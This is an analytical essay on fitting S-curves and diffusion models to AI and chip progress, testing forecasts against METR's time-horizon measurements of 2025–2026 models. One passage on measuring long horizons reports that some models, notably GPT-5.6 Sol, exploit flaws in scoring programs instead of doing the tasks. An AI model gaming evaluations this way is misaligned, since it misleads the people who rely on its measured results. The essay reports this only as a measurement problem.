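The leading language models have kept growing four- to fivefold a year, which the published model cannot reproduce. Suppose that language models far below their ceiling grew 9.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for notable language models from 2017 to 2024, and that the leading systems grew fivefold. If both have the same growth rate r, the leaders must already be at 29% of their ceiling. Because the ceiling of the network's leader does not rise, they would reach half of it within five months and slow to about threefold growth. Only separate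 values of r for the two groups would remove the contradiction.

Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which together give 5.2-fold annual growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for three quarters of that growth. According to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

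Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but this part of the trend has a ceiling. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit that frontier models should reach around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth would become about threefold, unless developers add chips faster. They will probably respond by pushing harder on another source of growth, as chipmakers did when they turned to multiple cores.

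Training compute can also fall between successive models, as it did when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes the drop to commercial pressure, since scaling up the new training methods would have taken time and OpenAI faced competitors. The drop does not appear in the data if y is defined as the record compute to date. It does appear if y tracks OpenAI's flagship models, and the diffusion model cannot produce such a fall.

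Epoch AI's *AI software progress* defines **algorithmic efficiency** as the ability to reach the same capability with less computation. Better algorithms, cleaner data and better training techniques all contribute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three close estimates of how long the compute needed takes to halve. They are 8 months from Epoch AI, 6 months from Anthropic head Dario Amodei and 7.5 months from a third group.

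Other definitions give very different rates. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an earlier model's benchmark score may fall 60-fold each year. One commenter thought 60-fold was too high but 3-fold too low.

A steady rise in efficiency is easy for the model to match and provides little evidence about diffusion. The calibrated r could also differ by a factor of nearly four depending on how efficiency is defined. Efficiency is still a good candidate for a neighbour. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some suspect it lacked the other companies' algorithmic improvements.

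Because prices fall, a modeller would use tokens per dollar as the level. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports a 600-fold drop, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, which is a halving about every six months. But this compares the only model on sale in 2020 with a budget model of 2025. Du finds that prices halve every 1.1 years within the cheap tier and every 1.55 years within the middle tier.

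The fits explain only 19% and 31% of the variation. For flagship models the figure is 3%, so there is effectively no trend. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, are the main cause. OpenAI charged $150 per million input tokens for o1-pro, five times the launch price of GPT-4. Tokens per dollar therefore fell, and the growth model cannot produce a decline.

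Du also finds that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, which he attributes to competition, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's entry at $0.14 per million tokens. DeepSeek later offered a reasoning model at $0.55 when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. A drop of that size in one launch reflects profit margins as well as technology, which makes prices a poor choice for y. Using the price of a fixed level of performance doesn't solve the problem, because in Epoch AI's data that price falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen.

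### A rival with no ceilings

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, explain long-run AI progress without any S-curves. They use a standard formula from economics:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Y is output, such as the number of AI papers or patents in a year. K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in computing jobs, and A only sets the scale. The exponent on K, 0.2, is the share of research organisations' output that does not go to wages, so it was not tuned to fit the AI data. Computing power doubles about every two years, so K^0.2 doubles about every ten years, which is how long papers and patents take to double.

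The formula, with A as its only fitted parameter, has an R-squared of 0.88 for papers and 0.93 for patents. These high values are weak evidence for the formula because both series rise so steadily. The formula fits recent measures of model performance, which double every 2.5 to 3 years, less well. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of all computing power, which they hold constant, has been rising.

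Their result matters most for the question in Roman and Bertolotti's title, because the AI winters of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000 do not stand out as exceptions to the formula. Funding and interest declined, but the output of papers and patents in these data did not stall, so a diffusion model has no stall to explain.

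## Fitting successive S-curves directly to data

The diffusion model is hard to fit because it needs several technologies measured in one unit, joined by a network that nobody has observed. Fitting a sum of S-curves to one measured series, such as the number of transistors per square millimetre, avoids both problems. Each S-curve adds its own height to the earlier ones, and the result is in the units of the data and in calendar years.

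### The formula and the fitting steps

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, write the sum like this:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ a_i / (1 + e^(−(t − m_i)/w_i))

L is the measured quantity in year t and a₀ is its starting value. Each curve i has three parameters. The height a_i is the amount the curve eventually adds. The midpoint m_i is the year when the curve has added half of that amount and is growing fastest. The width w_i sets the curve's speed, with growth from 10% to 90% of its height taking about 4.4 times the width. A fit with three curves therefore has ten parameters, three fewer than the published diffusion model.

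Fitting takes five steps:

1. Choose the series, and decide whether to measure errors on raw or logarithmic values.
2. Choose the number of curves and guess their heights, midpoints and widths. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, wrote a routine for this that looks for steep rises followed by flat stretches.
3. Let a program adjust the numbers until the squared errors are as small as possible.
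4. Repeat with more and fewer curves, and compare the fits with a criterion that penalises extra parameters.
5. Refit to resampled versions of the data to see how far the numbers move.

The third step is less automatic than it sounds. Jin and colleagues used the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which improves a guess little by little and stops at the nearest good fit, so two starting guesses can end in different places. Burg and Ausubel used a partly random search, which is less likely to get stuck. In Python, the Levenberg–Marquardt version is short:

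```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import curve_fit

def stack(t, base, *p):
    total = np.full(len(t), float(base))
    for a, m, w in zip(p[0::3], p[1::3], p[2::3]):
        total += a / (1 + np.exp(-(t - m) / w))
    return total

# starting value, then height, midpoint and width of each curve
guess = [0, 15, 1957, 2, 60, 1993, 7, 1000, 2023, 4]
best, cov = curve_fit(stack, years, counts, p0=guess)
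```

`years` and `counts` are arrays of the data. It helps to run the fit from many starting guesses and keep every answer that fits about equally well, because the spread of those answers shows how loosely the data constrain the curves.

### Memory chips

The oldest of the three cases has the clearest mechanism. Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, extended Bass's model of first purchases to products that replace one another, and applied it to generations of memory chips. With two generations, the sales of each are:

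S₁ = m₁F₁(1 − F₂)

S₂ = F₂(m₂ + m₁F₁)

F₁ and F₂ are Bass adoption curves, which rise from 0 at each generation's launch towards 1. The first generation would eventually sell m₁ chips per period if nothing replaced it. The second adds a new market of m₂ and takes customers from the first. If m₁ is 100, m₂ is 50, F₁ has reached 0.8 and F₂ has reached 0.5, the old chip sells 40 per period and the new one sells 65.

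Adding the two equations cancels the terms for customers who switch and leaves m₁F₁ + m₂F₂. Total sales are therefore a sum of S-curves, even though the old generation's sales fall to zero. The diffusion model does not allow such a decline.

The innovation and imitation coefficients usually stay about the same from one generation to the next, so a forecaster can reuse them and needs only a new generation's launch date and the size of the market it adds. Norton and Bass estimated their parameters from part of the data and projected shipments for later periods, so theirs is the only one of the three cases built around a hold-out test. Their model treats customers who upgrade from the old chip the same as those who skip it. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* corrects this by counting the two groups separately.

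### Intel's chip density

Burg and Ausubel used transistors per square millimetre instead of per chip, because chip area has also grown, doubling about every 8.3 years. They took the densest product of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild Semiconductor and then from Intel, and fitted three models to the logarithm of density.

| Model | Result | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential with one change of rate | Doubling every 17 months, then every 33 | −26 |
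| Two S-curves | Midpoints 1979 and 2008 | −40 |
| Six S-curves | Midpoints 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008 | −46 |

AICc, the corrected Akaike information criterion, is a score similar to the BIC but adjusted for small samples, and lower is better. If the errors are independent, the differences in AICc favour two S-curves over the exponential by about 1,100 to 1, and six S-curves over two by about 20 to 1. Every measurement after 1999 also lay above the exponential's line, a pattern that a single score can hide.

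The case for six waves is weaker than those odds suggest. The criterion penalizes the 18 parameters that six curves need, but not the routine that searched the data for steep rises followed by flat stretches. The performance of one company's best chip each year will tend to rise in steps anyway, because a manufacturer introduces a new production process only every few years. Still, the steps Burg and Ausubel describe, each at least a tenfold rise in about six years followed by at least three years of almost no growth, are the best evidence in the processor record for repeated stalls and restarts.

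The second curve in the two-curve fit has a ceiling of about 10 million transistors per square millimetre and is almost flat by 2021. At that density, the 57 billion transistors in Apple's M1 Max, released that year, would fill a square 7.5 centimetres on each side, more than ten times the chip's actual area. Apple doesn't use Intel's factories, so this is not a strict test of a curve fitted to Intel's products, but the industry had clearly passed the ceiling. Burg and Ausubel wrote that the next growth pulse "is due" and suggested that demand from AI might pay for it, but they could not predict from their curves when it would start.

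For the ceilings, the confidence intervals are safer to reuse than the central values. The six-curve table gives the last ceiling as 9.95 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, with an interval of 6.9 to 7.0, and the first ceiling in the two-curve table also lies outside its interval.

### Counting AI systems

Jin and colleagues applied the method to AI. Their main series, from Our World in Data, is the cumulative number of notable AI systems between 1950 and 2023, with 60 yearly values. They chose three curves because AI's history is usually described as three booms separated by two slumps.

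| Wave | Height (systems) | Midpoint | Width (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 | 2.3 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 | 7.3 |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024 | 4.3 |

In this fit, the current wave grew fastest around 2024. Jin and colleagues expect it to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. By 2040, two standard deviations after the midpoint, the curve has reached 97% of its height. They conclude that the technological singularity, when AI comprehensively surpasses people, is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

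Their evidence for the formula is how closely it fits:

| Formula | R-squared | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Three stacked S-curves | 0.9996 | 3% |
| Log-periodic power law | 0.9995 | 15% |
| One S-curve | 0.985 | 50% |
| Exponential | 0.945 | 35% |

The second row undermines the conclusion. Researchers in finance use the log-periodic power law to describe bubbles. In its usual form, growth speeds up, with oscillations, towards a critical date, which is nearly the opposite of a wave fading out. The two formulas are practically tied on the Akaike criterion, at 168.6 and 168.9. The stacked curves have a lower percentage error because they follow the small early values more closely, but those values are of little use for predicting the 2030s.

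### Why an R-squared of 0.9996 says little

A cumulative count can only rise, and adding up the years smooths out yearly variation. If a field publishes 50 papers one year and 150 the next, and keeps alternating for ten years, a straight line fits the running total with an R-squared of 0.993, even though a flat line through the yearly numbers explains none of their variation.

R-squared on raw values also depends mostly on the large recent numbers. Omitting the first wave of AI, which would make the curve 15 systems too low in every year, would lower R-squared by less than 0.01. Burg and Ausubel did not calculate R-squared because they considered it inappropriate for nonlinear models.

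Jin and colleagues' tables allow a stricter check because they also include separate fits for the three groups that make up the total: systems from academia, from industry and from collaborations between them. These three curves sum to 768 systems in 2023, and the curve fitted directly to the total gives 771. Because the two approaches describe nearly the same history, their forecasts should also agree.

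| Series | R-squared | Final ceiling (systems) | Midpoint of the current wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 0.9993 | 346 | 2017.6 |
| Industry | 0.9987 | 620 | 2022.8 |
| Collaboration | 0.9993 | 289 | 2021.7 |
| The three added together | – | 1,255 | about 2022 |
| Total, fitted directly | 0.9996 | 1,743 | 2024.5 |

Adding up the groups before fitting gives a different result from adding up their fitted curves, even with the same formula, fitting method and systems. The ceilings differ by almost 500 systems, or 39%, and the years of fastest growth by about two years, with one falling before the data end and the other after. The second dataset, papers on the preprint site arXiv, has the same problem. The ceilings of its eight research fields add up to about 274,000 papers, while the curve for all AI papers levels off at 389,000, even though the eight fields made up about 90% of that curve's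 value in 2023.

The published uncertainty bands do not show this disagreement. Jin and colleagues calculate them with a formula for the average of a straight-line fit, which accounts for the scatter of the points around the curve but not the uncertainty in the ceiling. Even the textbook version of that formula gives a band of only about three systems on either side of the curve in 2040.

### The forecasts after 2023

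Jin and colleagues describe their arXiv fits as cross-validation, but this means repeating the exercise on another dataset that also ends in 2023. A hold-out test needs later counts. The fit for computation and language, the arXiv category for research on language models, makes a bold forecast. It caps the cumulative number of papers at about 34,400 and puts the midpoint in early 2022, which implies the following:

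| Year | Cumulative papers | New papers that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16,400 | 3,900 |
| 2023 | 20,400 | 4,000 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | 3,700 |
| 2025 | 27,100 | 3,100 |
| 2026 | 29,500 | 2,300 |

For this forecast to come true, language research would have to shrink by over 40% in the three years after 2023, which is hard to believe of the field that produced ChatGPT. Even if the number of new papers stayed at its 2023 level, the cumulative count would pass the ceiling of 34,400 in the middle of 2027. At 30% annual growth, it would do so during 2026.

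A fair comparison has to count papers the same way. Authors can list a paper in several arXiv categories, and Jin and colleagues do not say whether they counted every listing or only the main one, or how they decided which papers were related to AI. A looser count could exceed 34,400 without contradicting the fit. To check, one can start from 2008, as they did, and try different counting rules until the total for 2023 is close to 20,400. That rule can then give the counts for 2024 to 2026.

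The two remaining series, the number of internet users and the average number of transistors in new GPUs, are about inputs to AI. Jin and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to each and found that both would be close to saturation after 2035. For GPUs, Epoch AI's physical argument for a plateau by 2035 is better evidence than the fitted curve. For internet users, an earlier forecast gives reason to doubt the curve. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that in 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but it is now about 92% in the United States. Modis had called his forecast notional, but internet adoption was an easy case for an S-curve, since a share of the population cannot exceed 100%.

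### Kurzweil's cascade

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but argues that each new technology builds on the ones before it. In his view, progress as a whole is "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, that add up to steady exponential growth. In 2005 he called this the Law of Accelerating Returns.

*The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes one such cascade, in which the density of hard drives roughly doubled every year for two and a half decades through the S-curves of five different storage technologies. A new curve can also bring faster progress than the old trend. The cost of sequencing a person's genome fell roughly in line with Moore's law until 2008, when a new generation of machines arrived, and then dropped from $340,000 to $4,200 by 2015.

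The exponential growth comes entirely from the assumption that new curves keep arriving on schedule, each higher than the last. Suppose each curve is ten times as high as the one before, the midpoints are ten years apart and each curve is three years wide. The total then grows tenfold in any ten-year period, and so doubles about every three years. If the midpoints are twenty years apart, the doubling time is about six years. If all the curves have the same height, the total grows linearly.

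Burg and Ausubel's six waves are consistent with either continued exponential growth or eventual levelling off. From 1966 to 2008 the ceilings of the waves rose about 490,000-fold, a doubling every 2.2 years. Each ceiling was between 8 and 22 times as high as the last, and the multiples showed no sign of shrinking, as Kurzweil would expect. But Burg and Ausubel also fitted another S-curve through the midpoints of the waves, and it levels off after one or two more pulses. They call this a speculative leap. Six points are too few to decide between the two readings, which also divide Kurzweil and Modis. Modis holds that anything subject to competition runs into natural limits, so the whole cascade must be part of a larger S-curve. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

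The practical objection is that a fit to past data cannot show when the next curve will begin. A fourth wave of AI systems ten times as high as the third, with a midpoint in 2050 and a width of three years, would have added only two systems to the total by 2023, which is less than the three-wave fit's typical error of about four. Jin and colleagues' data are therefore compatible with both that fourth wave and no fourth wave. An earlier start would be just as hard to detect, because the fit would make the third wave higher instead.

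Past intervals don't help much either, because the gap between successive generations of a technology ranges from about two years for memory chips to more than thirty for steelmaking. Fisher and Severini complain that the important events in S-curve histories have to come from outside the model, so that "the model assumes what it tries to explain". The outside event is the launch date in Norton and Bass's model and the fundamental breakthrough mentioned in Jin and colleagues' forecast.

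Forecasters can at least estimate the waiting time. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, did this with a model called Step And Wait, in which performance jumps by irregular amounts after irregular pauses. Both the amounts and the pauses depend on features such as a technology's age, its earlier jumps and the number of its rivals. Across 25 technologies in six markets, the model predicted better than two standard S-curves, the Bass and the Gompertz.

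### What a cause for the next curve is worth

A stacked fit does not predict when the next curve will start, whereas in the diffusion model growth restarts when a technology's neighbours are ahead of it. This is an advantage because the prediction can be tested. A stacked fit can accommodate any restart by adding another curve and any permanent stall by leaving it out, but the diffusion model is wrong if a technology stays flat for decades while its neighbours move far ahead, as happened with clock frequency.

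The drawback is that the diffusion model is much less flexible in describing the data, because it has a single growth rate. In Jin and colleagues' fit, the three waves have widths of 2.3, 7.3 and 4.3 years, so their early growth rates differ by a factor of about three. The diffusion model can't reproduce that variation, or Kurzweil's series of curves that are each steeper than the last.

There is also some evidence that neighbours may have the opposite effect. Sood and colleagues found that a technology with more competitors improves in smaller steps, with longer waits between them. In the diffusion model, having more neighbours that are ahead raises a technology's ceiling faster, but if neighbours are competitors, having more of them would slow it down. The model may still fit neighbours that supply one another, such as chips and the machines that make them.

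The two methods work best together. A stacked fit can date the restarts in a series without using the diffusion model, and the modeller can then check whether related technologies were ahead at those dates but not at others. Burg and Ausubel did a rough version of this by matching each wave to inventions after fitting it. They link the last wave, whose midpoint is 2008, to a way of printing circuits with ultraviolet lasers that researchers demonstrated in 1982 and chipmakers adopted commercially in the 1990s. As with the late rise in core counts, the published equations do not allow for such a delay.

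## Testing S-curve forecasts against AI capability since 2024

Counts of papers, chips and AI systems measure the activity around AI, but whether AI itself is levelling off depends on what the systems can do. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted S-curves to the best-known record of AI capability, which METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published since March 2025. They argue that a plateau fits this record about as well as continued exponential growth does. Developers have since released enough models to test the argument.

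### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where the length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them against the clock and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

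p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β is 1, a system with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. This curve is also logistic, but it is a function of task length rather than calendar time, so its shape is not evidence about whether progress will level off.

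The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system works on them. A system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person. It also does not have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

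The last step fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. In METR's first paper, the line had an R-squared of 0.98 and implied that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later data show faster growth. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the doubling time was still 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days for METR's latest fit from 2023 onwards, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

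METR does not fit a logistic curve to the trend because it has seen no slowdown, and data from the early part of such a curve barely constrain its ceiling.

### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues fitted one logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had marked as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the horizon grows fastest in minutes per month, fell on 6 June 2025. METR's paper had put the inflection far in the future.

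The date of fastest growth also determines the ceiling, since a logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling. In METR's data, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. The ceiling must therefore be about 200 minutes.

Their second model has a story behind it. They argue that progress in base models, which came from adding data and computing power, slowed because further scaling became too expensive. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, and training models to reason started a second wave. Ge and colleagues multiply the two:

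h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Base capability b and reasoning capability r are both logistic functions of release date, and r applies only to models that reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fit puts the inflection point of the base curve at 21 November 2024 and the inflection point of the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026. After that, growth slows unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

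A theorem supports the idea that several such waves can look like one exponential. It covers the product of any number of equally tall and equally fast logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, the product grows exponentially, at the sum of the curves' rates. Between the first and last midpoints it still grows, but its growth rate falls by one curve's rate each time a curve levels off. Three curves that each grow 10% a year give a product that grows about 30% a year, then 20%, then 10%. After the last midpoint, the product is within a factor of four of its ceiling. The proof treats each curve as an exponential before its midpoint and a constant after it, and shows that the resulting errors stay within a fixed factor.

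The theorem fits METR's record less well than the fitted formula does. Every logistic curve bends downwards throughout on a logarithmic scale, so the growth rate of a product of them can only fall, but METR's horizons grew faster after 2023. The fitted formula allows this acceleration because of the 1 in its bracket. Reasoning adds almost nothing while r is tiny and then starts to multiply the horizon, so growth can accelerate before it slows.

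Ge and colleagues compare the fits by their mean squared error in minutes. Taking the square root gives the typical miss:

| Formula | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base S-curve times reasoning S-curve | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Product of two flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Product of two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

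They rightly call this comparison unfair. Only the single S-curve was fitted by minimising the error that the table reports. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the three product formulas were fitted by maximising the likelihood of the successes and failures on individual tasks. The product formulas also have more parameters than METR's line, and every model is scored on the data used to fit it.

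Because the errors are in raw minutes, the table also mostly ranks the formulas on the handful of models from 2025.

### The forecasts against later models

Ge and colleagues ask for later data to decide between the forecasts. Their product model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026. After that, the exponential keeps climbing while the product model starts to flatten. The table below compares both, and the single S-curve, with METR's measurements of later models. The exponential starts from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's time horizon of 173 minutes and doubles every 196 days.

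| Model | Date | Measured horizon (95% interval) | Seven-month exponential | One S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5–66) | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) | 4 hours | 3 hours |
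| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | no reliable figure | 6 hours | 3 hours |

The GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the Mythos figure comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

The single S-curve failed within three months of the preprint. Its ceiling is a little over three hours, while the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours and the interval for Mythos at eight and a half. The first sign of this came seven weeks before the preprint, on 19 December 2025, when METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page at 289 minutes on the old suite. That estimate alone could not have settled the question, because its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included the ceiling.

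Those intervals leave out errors in the human times, which might reconcile the measurements with the curve if they were large enough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, finds that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing by 2.3 still leaves Opus 4.6 at about five hours and Mythos at seven. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the post could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

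The seven-month exponential was also too low. It reaches 12 hours only at the end of December 2026, more than ten months after Opus 4.6 did. The product model follows almost the same path until July, so both forecasts were already too low before they were supposed to diverge.

The faster exponential that METR published in January 2026, before the release of Opus 4.6, was the most accurate forecast. With a doubling time of 131 days from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, it gives about 9 hours in early February 2026 and 11 hours in mid-March. Both values are within the measured intervals but below the central estimates.

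There is less evidence for the months after July. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, capability on tasks that a program can check was still rising exponentially, consistent with METR's side of the disagreement. AI systems looked weaker on work that needs judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations the systems designed for them useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

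A plateau could still come. Refitting the S-curves to the 2026 data can give a later inflection, just as the estimated turning point kept moving in Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemic. Ge and colleagues also said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. But their S-curves proved more fragile than the exponential, and they erred in the direction that METR's objection to logistic fits would suggest.

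### Too few long tasks

METR lost the ability to measure the best models reliably just before the two projections diverge. Its enlarged suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more and only five take 16 hours or longer. METR timed people on only five of the 31, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. In a progress report, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated by February, and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

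To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why the upper end of its interval is as high as 66 hours. Lee points out that the data therefore could not show whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. The lower ends of the intervals are more reliable, and the test of the single S-curve depends only on them.

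Cheating makes long time horizons even harder to measure. Some models exploit flaws in the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR (2026) found more of this in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run in the same setup. R&D World reports that the model's horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, which is METR's rule, and above 270 hours if they count as successes. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the program had scored as successes.

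The upper limit of a test can also look like a limit on the technology. If METR had kept plotting time horizons on its old task suite without a warning, the points would eventually have bunched up near the length of the longest tasks, and a logistic curve would have fitted them very well.

### What a longer horizon means

Even with plenty of long tasks, the step from a three-minute to a thirty-minute horizon may not represent the same progress as the step from thirty minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, using item-response theory, which examiners use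 to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together.

The relationship between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is for an AI system is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for the system than a 5-minute one. A small improvement in ability can therefore raise the length of tasks a model can complete from 2 minutes to 30.

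Their formulas beat METR's in all 12 comparisons on task families left out of the fitting, mainly because they did better on GPT-4-era systems, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The critique therefore bears on the period when Ge and colleagues see gains from base models levelling off and gains from reasoning taking over. Some of the measured rise in that period comes from how length in minutes relates to difficulty in METR's tasks.

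Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Neither their formula nor METR's uses release dates to estimate horizons, so the straight line on the logarithmic chart is not an artifact of either formula. They also plotted each system's ability without converting it into minutes, and the rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R-squared 0.996). Because the rescaling is logarithmic, the same progress is a straight line when measured in ability and an exponential when measured in minutes, which may be the most useful result for anyone fitting growth curves.

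The inflection point therefore also depends on the unit. The date of 6 June 2025 applies to a curve measured in minutes. A modeller who used ability as the level y in the diffusion model would see linear growth, which an exponential start with a common growth rate r cannot produce.

METR's longer tasks create a new version of this problem. Existing tasks go up to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same pace beyond that. If it rises more slowly, the next horizons will jump, and if it rises faster, they will appear to stall. Nguyen and Fithian suggest checking the conversion whenever the suite grows.

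### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, also uses item-response theory, but it combines results from many benchmarks into one score and does not use human completion times. As a result, a point on the index has no everyday meaning.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, so the same ratio can be used to convert the single S-curve's forecast into ECI points. Its ceiling of 200 minutes is about a fifth of a doubling above GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes, which would allow about one more ECI point before progress ends.

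ECI scores have kept rising steadily, and they make the spring of 2026 look less dramatic than METR's time horizons do. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a sceptical response to the Mythos result, Marcus notes that Mythos was not far off the existing ECI trend, and that METR's chart covers software tasks and requires only 50% success. The index shows no sign of a plateau, and perhaps less acceleration than the horizons suggest.

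Naam's main complaint is about the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. Google and OpenAI have published data on how often AI agents complete their own researchers' tasks. After an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Horizons derived from the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have if it had followed the trend in METR's chart.

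I think this is a good argument against reading METR's hours as hours of office work, but it gives little support to the S-curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so both series will eventually be S-curves, but they were still climbing steeply in October.

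### Reasoning training in a fixed network

The wave of progress that began with o1 looks like the stall and restart that the diffusion model is meant to explain. Ge and colleagues describe base models as running into a limit and a related technique as taking over. But their explanation differs from Roman and Bertolotti's, and the diffusion model's equations do not treat reasoning training the way this stall-and-restart account requires.

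Suppose the growth model treats base models as one technology and reasoning training as its neighbour. In September 2024 reasoning training was new and base models were far ahead, so in the equations base models would raise the ceiling of reasoning training while their own ceiling stayed the same. This is half right, since reasoning training works only if the base model is already strong. But the growth model gives each technology its own level and has no way to combine the two into the capability that users see. Ge and colleagues, by contrast, get their second wave by multiplying one curve by another.

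It seems more natural to call reasoning training a new technology, but the published network cannot add one, because all ten technologies exist from the start and the links between them never change. A modeller could instead give reasoning a tiny level in 2019. With a doubling time of seven months, a technology grows about 1,200-fold between early 2019 and September 2024, so one that started at roughly a thousandth of its 2024 level would be too small to notice until then. An early start has some precedent, since researchers were prompting models to reason step by step years before o1. But choosing the starting level to match a known date provides no better evidence than adding another curve to a stacked fit.

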